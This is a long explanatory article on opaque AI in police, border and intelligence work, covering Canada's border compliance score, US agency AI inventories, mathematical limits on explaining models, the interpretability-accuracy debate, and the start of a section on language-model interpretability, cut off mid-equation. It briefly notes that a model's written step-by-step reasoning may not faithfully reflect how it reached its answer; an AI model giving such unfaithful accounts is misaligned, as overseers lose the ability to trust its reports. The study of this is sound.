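# Opaque AI in Security Services: Can Public Safety Be Delegated to Systems Nobody Can Fully Explain?

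## What makes an AI system opaque, and what do security services use AI for?

Security services, meaning intelligence agencies, police forces and border agencies, use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, sort and assess more material than their staff could read. Many of these systems are *opaque*, which means that the people who use them, oversee them or live with their results cannot tell why a system gave a particular output. Such an output may lead an officer to search a car, open an investigation or refuse someone entry. Governments therefore have to decide how much public safety work to give to systems that nobody can fully explain.

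In September 2025, Canada's border agency was using a tool called the Traveller Compliance Indicator at six land crossings, which the government has not identified. The tool gives each person entering a "compliance score", which officers use in deciding whether to send the traveller or their goods for a closer, "secondary" examination, according to CIC News' *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (2025). The agency built the tool itself. It draws in real time on data already held in several government systems and flags people at higher risk of breaking border rules, according to CP24's *CBSA to expand use of AI screening tool at land borders* (2025). The agency plans to have it at every land crossing by late 2027, and later at airports and seaports.

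Suppose an officer at a crossing like these sees a bad score for a driver but no reason for it. The officer is the *operator*, the person who uses the system's output. The driver asks why she has to pull over, and the officer can say only that the computer flagged her. If she complains, the matter may reach an *overseer*, meaning a court, inspector, commissioner or legislative committee that checks the agency from outside the operation. All of them lack an *explanation*, an account given to a particular person of why the system produced an output or how it behaves in general. An account that satisfies an engineer may be useless to the driver.

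An explanation can also be plausible but wrong. A *faithful* explanation names the factors that determined the output. If the officer's screen showed "unusual travel pattern" when the model had reacted to the car's registration plate, the explanation would not be faithful.

### Why a trained model does not read as rules

Here, a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers describing a traveller into a score. A border agency could write one by hand. It might give three points for an earlier customs offence, two for a rental car due back in another country, and one for crossing between midnight and five in the morning, then send anyone with four points or more to a secondary examination. A driver with an old offence who arrives at 2 a.m. would get four points and be examined solely because of those two facts. This is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow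 directly.

In a trained model, nobody picks the three, the two and the one. Engineers collect past examples, such as records of travellers and what officers found when searching them. They start the model with arbitrary values, and a program adjusts those values in small steps until the outputs come close to the recorded results. The adjustable values are the model's *parameters*. Most are *weights*, which set how much one number contributes to the next.

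The usual design is a neural network, which Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes as an input layer and an output layer with one or more "hidden" layers between them. Each unit in a hidden layer takes the numbers *x* from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

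A small network might take 50 facts about a traveller, pass them through two hidden layers of 100 units each and produce one score. It would have 15,301 parameters: 5,100 leading into the first hidden layer, 10,100 into the second and 101 into the output. That is tiny by current standards. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion.

An engineer can print all 15,301 numbers, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense, but the printout contains no rule about customs offences. A weight of 0.37 between two units has no meaning by itself. Its effect depends on what the other units in the layer are doing for this particular traveller, and one unit commonly responds to several combinations of facts that a person would never group together. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* that earlier software could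 find only the patterns its programmers had specified, whereas these systems extract patterns from examples. Agencies want these systems because they can find patterns that nobody specified, which is also why nobody can look up the rule afterwards.

An older Canadian programme shows what overseers lose when a system relies on a table of weights instead of a written list of indicators. The border agency picked out air passengers using written "scenarios" made up of indicators, so Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) could go through the supporting documents scenario by scenario. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* singled out weakly documented scenarios and a well-substantiated one, and identified behavioural indicators that either were protected grounds under discrimination law or did nothing to narrow the search.

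*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. The research that tries to increase it is also called interpretability. When nobody can read a model directly, a second method can explain its output afterwards, for instance by changing one fact about the driver at a time and seeing how the score changes. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*, and researchers have to test whether it is faithful to the model.

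### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

The border score and face matches both come from *narrow systems*, which are built for a single defined task with a measurable output. In an early example from intelligence work, researchers at the University of Missouri built a network in 2017 to find surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China. Blanchard and Taddeo report that it was as accurate as human analysts, at 90%, and eighty times faster. People could make that comparison without understanding the network's weights, because a missile site is either there or not.

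A *general-purpose model* can attempt almost any task described to it in written instructions. It is usually a large language model, which is a very large network trained on text. An analyst may ask it to translate an intercepted letter, then to judge whether the writer is lying. No single answer key covers both tasks, and the agency cannot list in advance everything its staff will ask. Unlike the border score, language models also produce something resembling reasons. Many write step-by-step text, called *written reasoning* or chain of thought, before they answer. This text gives an operator more information than a bare number does, but it may not faithfully explain the answer.

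### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* describes three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state could explain its system but chooses not to. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the way machine learning works at scale. The calculation involves so many interacting quantities that even a skilled reader with full access cannot restate it as human reasoning.

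The distinction is useful because each cause has a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for missing skill. Neither helps much with the third cause, which calls for better interpretability research or a simpler model. All three causes apply at the border crossing. The agency has a legitimate reason for secrecy, because smugglers would study a published scoring method. A judge with a security clearance could see the method but would still face the other two causes.

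Müller, a philosopher, treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person, so the same system can be opaque to a driver and clear to its programmer. He starts from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which says a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. Müller then divides opacity into three kinds, which partly overlap with Burrell's. "Shallow" opacity affects only people outside the institution, and the institution itself could find out the reasons if it wanted to. "Standard" opacity also affects experts, including the people who built the system. With "deep" opacity, experts cannot possibly know the reasons.

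The common claim that AI is opaque even to its makers thus describes what Müller calls *standard* opacity. His argument for deep opacity is that nobody can say what a set of records will reveal, because that depends on methods no one has yet invented and on other records that someone may later combine with it. People have repeatedly released datasets they believed were anonymous, and others have then identified individuals in them. Likewise, an agency that stores travel records cannot say what a future model will extract from them.

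That is a good argument about privacy, but it does not show that we can never learn why a network flagged one driver. Müller wavers on this point. He describes standard opacity as covering what experts can know "even after research", and later contrasts deep opacity with a kind that an expert analyst can overcome.

### Four questions that get confused

Arguments about opaque systems often go wrong because people use evidence about one question to answer another. These arguments involve at least four questions: how the model works, why it gave a particular output, how often it is right, and whether the agency is allowed to use it.

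A complete account of how the network works would not give its error rate, which also depends on who drives up to the booth, and in particular on the *base rate*, the share of real cases (actual smugglers or attackers) in the population being screened. The error rate, in turn, would not explain why the network flagged the driver. A system may be right about most travellers and have flagged her because of a mistyped date of birth. A system can also be fully understood and still be impermissible. Anyone can explain the hand-written points score in a sentence, but it would become unlawful in many countries if the agency added two points for religion.

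Müller argues that when people ask why a decision went against them, they want a justification, the considerations that are supposed to make the decision right, and not just a causal account of units and weights. For Müller, the aim is that the humans who use an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they based on it. On that view, the duty to answer stays with the officer, and what matters about the system is whether the officer can still explain a decision based on it.

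### Degrees of delegation

*AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin, defines intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service in order to reduce uncertainty and gain an advantage. Martin writes that policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and police cannot be present while a terrorist group plots an attack, so officers recruit sources, photograph missile sites from space and intercept messages. If that is right, a minister who reads an assessment already depends on a process she cannot inspect. An AI system adds another step to that process, but no one can question it as they would an analyst.

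*Delegation* to a system means letting it do part of a security task, and the part can be small or large.

| Degree | What the system does | What is left to the officer | At the border crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds, translates or summarises material | Judging all of it | Brings up the driver's earlier crossings |
| Rank | Scores people or items, or puts them in order | Choosing where to draw the line | Shows a compliance score |
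| Recommend | Proposes a particular step | Accepting or refusing it | Flags the driver for secondary examination |
| Decide | Settles the matter | Carrying out the result | Orders the search |
| Act | Settles it and carries it out | At most a review afterwards | Keeps the barrier down |

### Uses on the public record

The inventories of AI uses that US federal agencies publish are the firmest public evidence of how AI is used in police and border work. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, listed 238 uses. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that 86 of them were for law enforcement, including 49 at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and 29 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS classed 35 of the 86 as "high-impact", the federal label for a system whose output is "a principal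 basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI had 50 uses in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier, and that nine of the 50 were high-impact.

An inventory entry confirms that a tool exists and records what the agency says it is for, but a missing entry is weak evidence that a tool doesn't exist. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, acknowledges withholding some information. In February 2025 the DHS inspector general found that DHS had at first left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition. ICE's live translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the public inventory listed it as not yet deployed until the July 2026 update, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals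 the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, October 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

Many of the confirmed tools *retrieve*. They include the translation tool and a face recognition tool that helps officers detect fraud in visa applications, which DHS describes as an advanced search function. *Ranking* is also well documented. The FBI was using AI to prioritise incoming tips by 2024, according to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). From 2019, ICE used a "Hurricane Score" to rate from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The July 2026 inventory lists it as retired.

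Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for immigration agents, *recommends* an identity, but the agent decides what to do about it. FedScoop reported that ICE was using the app in the field in January 2026 while still working on its impact assessment. The FBI has begun five projects meant to generate investigative leads, which are recommendations about whom to look at next, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*.

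DHS says that a person always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, which would keep its enforcement tools at "recommend" or below. Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, disputes this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), using the example of the border surveillance towers made by the company Anduril. The towers' software detects a moving object, judges whether it is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS rates the system as not high-impact because it "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude argues that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

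She has the stronger argument about the towers, and her point applies more widely than she says. An agent can check an alert by looking at the camera image, but nobody checks the stretches of desert that produced no alert, so the software's output there is in effect the final decision. The same is true of a tip that a ranking model puts at the bottom of a long pile.

Her more general claim, that a person who has seen an AI output can no longer judge independently of it, is too broad, since it would apply equally to an informant's rumour. But a recognised form of what she describes is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubts. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

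Public evidence of uses further up the scale is mostly military. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the Defense Department's total at 378 AI uses as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, describes Maven, a system that picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Maven thus ranks and recommends in very large volumes. The auditors also examined automatic target recognition, a term that covers recognising a target but not the separate step of attacking it, and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. None of these figures should be assumed to apply to police or border agencies.

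### Intelligence agencies: announced and inferred uses

There is no list of this kind for intelligence agencies, and most of what the public knows comes from officials' announcements. By 2024, the CIA was using AI to translate, transcribe and sort material, and had a platform called OSIRIS that used a language model to summarise open sources, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). In 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "co-workers" on all the agency's analytic platforms, which would draft assessments and look for patterns while officers kept the final judgment. *CIA moves to embed AI across intelligence workflows* adds that the agency had produced its first "autonomous" intelligence report, but in the same sentence describes it as "generated with AI assistance". The two descriptions imply different degrees of delegation, and the announcement does not make clear which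 is accurate.

GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* reports that the agency's chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, has likewise said that critical decisions and risk assessments stay with people. In mid-2026, the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, instead emphasized that a risk-free approach to new technology does not exist and that the agency cannot wait for one, in remarks quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

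British agencies disclose less. In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said jointly that their services used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large volumes of data. Outsiders infer the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, concludes that agencies "appear" to use AI on vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify intelligence targets. It draws on leaked documents, procurement notices and policy statements. In the accompanying report, Privacy International acknowledges that it also relied on assumptions based on other countries' uses of AI and on what the tools can do.

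An AI tool's ability to do a task is only weak evidence that security services use it that way, but it is some evidence, since an agency with a mass of data has an obvious motive to use a tool that can search it. The inference is safest for translation and summarising, which officials have said agencies use AI for, and least safe for predicting what a named person will do. Blanchard and Taddeo listed such prediction among the uses that others envisaged for intelligence agencies, including identifying potential terrorists and people who might be open to recruitment as sources, but found that most commentators doubted it could work for individual events.

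## Does a more complex model have to be harder to explain?

The view that AI systems must become harder to explain as they improve combines two separate claims: that a complex model has no simple explanation, and that an accurate model has to be complex. A version of the first has been proved. The second has to be tested by experiment, and the results for tables of facts about travellers differ from those for photographs. Many writers on AI treat opacity as an unavoidable result of scale. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that as models gain parameters and training data, their workings become "irreducible to simple causal narratives", and that this is a lasting property of the mathematics. An agency that accepts this argument will expect to lose some ability to explain its systems each time it improves them.

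### What the mathematics proves

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes it. It measures how much pattern there is to exploit, not apparent size. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of the characters "01" written out a million times, which a single line of code can produce. A million random digits have no such shortcut. Parameter counts can therefore mislead. An engineer could set the weights of the 15,301-parameter network described earlier so that it flags exactly the same drivers as the hand-written points score, and the function it computes would then have very low complexity.

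Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second, simpler function *g* that imitates the model *f*. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, he defines an *explanation error function*:

ε(k) = the smallest error that any *g* with K(g) ≤ k can achieve

Here k is the maximum length of the explanation. Raising k never increases the error. The error is certain to reach zero only when k reaches K(f), because the model can then serve as its own explanation.

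Rao's *complexity gap theorem* is that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a small constant must disagree with it on at least one input. Suppose the explanation *g* agreed with the model *f* on every input. They would then be the same function, so the short program for *g* would also compute *f*. That program would be shorter than K(f), which is a contradiction because K(f) is the length of the shortest program for *f*.

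The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition. The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one disagreement. There might be millions, or just a single one for a combination of facts that no real traveller will ever present.

A counting argument shows that a typical function has no short description. Suppose the border agency records 20 yes/no facts about each traveller. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a flagging system has to assign "examine" or "wave through" to each one, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible systems. There are fewer than 2^1,001 programs of at most 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of ordinary text. Even if each program described a different system, they would cover fewer than one in 2^1,047,000 of the possible systems, so a system picked at random almost certainly has no description that short.

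Accepting an approximate description barely helps. Rao argues that any short explanation of a random function gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. With 20 facts and 1,000 bits, the inequality he uses implies that, for almost every system, every such description is wrong on at least 48% of the combinations, hardly better than a coin toss. He also extends the claim to descriptions nearly as long as the full table of answers, which can't be right, because a description a little over half that length could list half the answers, guess the rest and do better than his limit allows. His result still holds for explanations the length of a sentence.

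Explanations can also grow very quickly with the number of facts a system uses. If the facts are now measured on a scale, like age or hours since the last crossing, one way to describe a smoothly varying score is to divide each scale into ten steps and record the score for every combination of steps, or cell. Three facts make 1,000 cells, and twenty make 10²⁰, more than ten billion for every person alive. In Rao's general version, the score cannot change faster than some rate L, and describing it to within an error δ takes on the order of (L/δ)^d cells for d facts. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by eight with three facts and by about a million with twenty.

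This is only an upper limit. The grid always works, but a much shorter description may work too. For example, "average all twenty numbers" completely describes one such score. Rao argues for a matching lower limit, but he assumes that a short program can divide the inputs into only a limited number of regions, and the averaging rule is a counterexample.

Real data are also easier to describe than the grid suggests, because facts about people are correlated and most cells of the grid stay empty. Someone who drives a lorry to the same depot every Tuesday, for example, differs from other travellers in many recorded ways at once. Rao allows for this by using an exponent of ten, rather than 1,000, when data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a ten-dimensional surface.

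### One driver or the whole system

All of this concerns *global* explanations, which have to hold for every input. A *local* explanation can be far simpler because it has to hold only for one case and others close to it. Suppose a score out of 100 changes by at most two points for each year of a traveller's age, and the agency will tolerate an error of ten points. Then a single number is accurate enough for everyone who is within five years of the driver's age and otherwise like her. In Rao's terms, one constant is enough within a distance of δ/L. Rao claims that the explanation stays almost as short for wider neighbourhoods, but he doesn't count the space needed to record a score for each part of the neighbourhood.

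Local explanations are more useful to the driver than to a reviewer. The driver wants to know what put her over the threshold, and "the earlier offence, for someone arriving at this hour" may be a good answer. A reviewer who wants to know whether the system treats two nationalities alike cannot learn that from a file of local explanations, because each is valid only near its own case.

When the output is long, even a single case may have no short explanation. Suzuki and Wang prove that a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. An explanation is completely faithful if one can recover the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. The idea of the proof is that if a model predicts the right answer well, anyone who has such an explanation needs only a few extra bits to reconstruct the answer. The explanation must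 therefore contain nearly as much information as the answer adds to the question. For a five-page assessment written by a language model, that may be a lot of information.

The limit does not apply to a single border flag, which is only a yes or no. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "this driver's probability is 0.83" would count as a completely faithful explanation of her case because it reproduces the output exactly, even though it gives her no reason for the flag. Their result also leaves open how good a partly faithful explanation can be, and they advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

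### How hard it is to find the reason

A short explanation may exist and still be very hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computing it takes to answer questions about a single output. One such question is how to find a *smallest sufficient reason*, the smallest set of facts about a case that settles the output whatever the other facts are. Under the hand-written points score, an old customs offence and an arrival at 2 a.m. are together a sufficient reason, but neither is enough alone.

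The search is easy in a linear model, which adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold. A program ranks the facts by how strongly they push towards the output and checks whether the top one is enough, then the top two, and so on.

A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions. The path a case takes through it immediately gives a sufficient reason for the result, but not always the smallest one. Finding the smallest is NP-complete, even for an ordinary decision tree, so every known method can require a search that grows explosively with the size of the tree.

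A neural network is harder still to explain, because it is hard even to check a proposed reason. If a case has 50 yes/no facts and the proposed reason specifies five of them, the other 45 can combine in about 35 trillion ways, any of which might reverse the output.

In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means no method can guarantee such moderate growth, under standard but unproved assumptions.

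| Question about a flagged driver | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fewest facts that were enough to flag her? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| Are these particular facts enough? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that would have cleared her? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| With some facts fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to a flag? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

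Neural networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for hardest, in every row, which fits the common belief that they are the least interpretable. The order of the other two models depends on the question. Even where linear models and networks are both labelled "hard", a program can quickly get a good approximate count for the linear model but not for the network. Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six, given some restrictions on the weights and an unproved assumption.

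Later work extends the approach to other kinds of explanation. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) covers statements such as "even if you had arrived at noon, you would have been flagged", and finds them easier to compute for linear models and decision diagrams than for neural networks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares how hard it is to compute explanations of single outputs and of a model's general behaviour.

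These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every network, but a program may still find the smallest reason for this driver, in this network, within seconds. They also measure a computer's effort rather than a person's, and Barceló and colleagues do not offer them as a definition of human understanding. An officer can follow a decision tree that fits on one page even though its smallest sufficient reasons are hard to compute.

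### From the theorems to real models

The counting argument barely applies to a system that an agency might buy, because trained models are not random functions. A full table of answers for 50 yes/no facts would take 2⁵⁰ bits, more than a quadrillion. The small network with 15,301 parameters takes about 490,000 bits to write out at 32 bits per parameter, so it is already an extreme compression of the table. The complexity gap theorem does apply to the network, but the gap depends on the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which could be close to 490,000 bits or could be 500. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the agency cannot find out how large the gap is.

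Program length is also a poor guide to what people understand. A good explanation may have to be short, but being short is far from enough. A modern cipher takes only a few pages of code, yet its designers chose it so that nobody could see how the output depends on the key. In a network, the training program, the past records and the random starting values together determine every weight. If the records are few, all three make up a fairly short and perfectly faithful description of the model, but the driver would understand no more after an officer read it to her.

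And the error the theorem guarantees may be harmless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for a model and requires it to be accurate only for the questions someone has chosen to ask. If the question is whether the time of day ever outweighs a clean record, slight errors in the stand-in's scores don't matter.

This defence works only if somebody measures the error on the cases that matter. Suppose a system flags one traveller in a hundred. The explanation "it never flags anyone" agrees with the system 99% of the time but is worthless. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that an explanation taken from a simplified stand-in can differ from the original model's explanation by an arbitrarily large amount. An agency that reports high overall agreement should therefore also report agreement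 among the people it flagged. Rao's further theorem, about what regulators can demand, also depends on how much error counts as negligible.

An agency can also tell overseers a lot about a model that nobody can interpret, without producing a simpler imitation of it. It can disclose the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the pattern of errors across groups. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that people often overstate technical opacity, because this kind of disclosure is possible.

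### Does accuracy require complexity?

An agency could avoid most of these difficulties by using a simple model if it were just as accurate, but the usual view is that it would be less accurate. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes interpretability as generally falling as accuracy rises, from rule sets and decision trees to deep networks.

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University disputes this for most tabular data (data in rows and columns) when the outcome depends partly on chance. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. This is probably true of border searches. Whether an officer finds anything depends partly on luck and on how well the smuggler hid the goods, so a model that relies on past offences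 might be right as often as one that relies on routes and vehicles.

She argues that this chance element, or noise, favours simple models. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, because they have partly learned chance patterns in the old ones. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. A large set of good models probably includes some that a person can read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes this last step precise. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, then a large enough set of good complex models must contain several simple ones. That condition may not hold for a particular agency's data.

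Rudin came to this view through a project that began in 2007 and aimed to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and electrical records, some dating back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear model. The power company's engineers could read the simple model, so they spotted problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions.

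She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Such models include short decision trees and *additive models*, which give each fact its own curve and add up the results. She does not claim that linear models are always enough. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall steadily with age, but an additive model can let it drop through a person's twenties and then level off, and anyone can look at the curve.

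Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) supported her in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. But opaque models have since improved. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) included TabICLv2, a large pretrained network that reads a table of cases with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four collections of datasets.

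| Model | Can a person follow it? | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | No | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Linear rule fitted to each case | In part | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Best model made of many trees | No | 84.9 | 86.7 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Additive model (explainable boosting machine) | Yes | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

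Both sides can use these figures. Logistic regression trails the leader by 6 to 11 points, and the additive model closes 45% to 80% of that gap, which supports Rudin's complaint that people see a steep trade-off because they test models that are too simple. The additive model also roughly matches the best tree-based models on two of the four collections, but it trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems and could not. That now looks too strong, although these collections were not chosen for noise, so they do not test her exact claim. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited training to 1,600 rows, far fewer than a border agency would have, and the gaps might differ with millions.

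The linear rule in the second row is Eisenberg and colleagues' own method. It recovers most of the lost accuracy and is 0.3 to 1.6 points behind TabICLv2. For each new case, the opaque network selects up to 400 similar past cases. A program then fits a linear correction to those cases and adds it to a general linear rule. The combined rule makes the prediction, so the contributions of individual facts add up exactly to the score.

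The driver's nationality could show a contribution of zero and still affect her score, because the network used it to choose which past travellers to compare her with. Eisenberg and colleagues say that a zero does not mean the whole system ignores a fact. An overseer looking for discrimination would need to know this, since the rule on the screen would show no use of nationality.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method that also relies partly on an opaque network. The method predicts by taking a weighted average of past outcomes, whose weights are visible, and it came within 0.2% of the opaque model TabICL on 55 datasets. An officer could see which earlier travellers counted most against the driver, but not why the network rated them as similar. In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, the better version of this method was 0.5 to 4.6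 points behind the newer TabICLv2. A claim that interpretability barely reduces performance can therefore become outdated when a stronger opaque model appears.

Other recent results are similar. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network, designed to be interpretable, that outperformed simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested and either matched opaque models or fell somewhat behind them. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews earlier studies, including one of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. Another of those studies, on real policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

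Choosing an interpretable model takes work too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. In yes/no classification, such as a border flag, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which would do best. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. The study did not test opaque models, so its results do not bear on the trade-off itself, but they show that an agency that gives up after trying one decision tree has learned little about how well other interpretable models would perform.

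For scores based on records, an interpretable model is usually between zero and about five percentage points less accurate than a more complex one. An agency can measure the difference for itself by training both kinds of model on the same data. A difference of three points would mean 300 more wrong calls in every 10,000 travellers. Before deciding whether the interpretable model is worth it, the agency would also have to know whether those errors are missed smugglers or needless searches, which average accuracy does not show. Rudin proposes a rule in favour of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

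### Images, speech and free text

Rudin herself accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. Each column in a table already means something to a person, such as "earlier offence" or "age", but a single pixel in a photograph means nothing on its own. If the camera moves slightly, almost every pixel changes while the face in the picture stays the same. A points score for individual pixels would therefore be useless, as would one for individual instants of a sound recording. Single words carry more meaning, but changing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as in "he has no weapon" and "he has a weapon".

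Rudin attributes the difference to noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so chance in the outcome does not limit complex models, and there may not be many simple models that perform as well. This explanation covers face matching and the search for missile sites, but it does not settle the mixed cases that are common in security work. A tip to the FBI is free text, but whether it leads anywhere is as uncertain as the result of a border search. By her reasoning, that uncertainty favours a simple model, but a simple model cannot use the tip until a person or another system has extracted information from the text.

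The task could be split between a language model and a short points score. The model would extract stated facts from each tip, such as whether it names a person, a place or a weapon, and the score would then rank the tips. The extraction would still be opaque, but an analyst could check each extracted fact against the original message, which nobody can do with a single number that a network computes from the whole text. A tip that mattered because of its tone, or because of a detail nobody had thought to list, would get a low score.

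## How far can anyone tell why a large language model gave its answer?

When a language model rates a tip or drafts an assessment, an engineer can look for its reasons in its written explanation or in the numbers it computes on the way to the answer. Anyone can read the explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The numbers are the actual calculation, but they have no labels showing what they represent. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of large language models on its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

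### More concepts than neurons

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer changes the list, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations differ for every text, so the reason for a particular answer has to be somewhere in the activations.

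Few of a model's units, or neurons, stand for a single concept, so an overseer can't count on finding a "weapon" neuron and checking whether it was active while the model processed a tip. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. Such a pattern works like a direction in space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks. One network had to pass five concepts through two neurons, and training spread the five directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

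With the concepts arranged in a pentagon, the network can identify one concept at a time correctly but can make errors when two are present together. It reads a concept by measuring how far the activations point in that concept's direction. If a single concept is present at strength 1, its own reading is 1. The readings for its two neighbours are cos 72°, or 0.31, and those for the two far corners are cos 144°, or −0.81. A rule that treats anything up to 0.31 as absent removes all four false readings. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the network misses both. The concept between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network detects it although it is absent.

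Superposition therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together. Most pairs do rarely occur together; few texts, for example, mention both customs forms and coral reefs. A large model also has thousands of neurons per layer instead of two, which leaves room for far more directions with much less interference. But superposition makes the model harder to interpret, because the concepts lie along directions that nobody has listed.

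### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find those directions. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model, perhaps 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, perhaps a million numbers and nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry in f is the strength of one *feature*, and W_d holds the direction that belongs to each feature. The rebuilt copy is x̂. Training makes this *loss* as small as possible:

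L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

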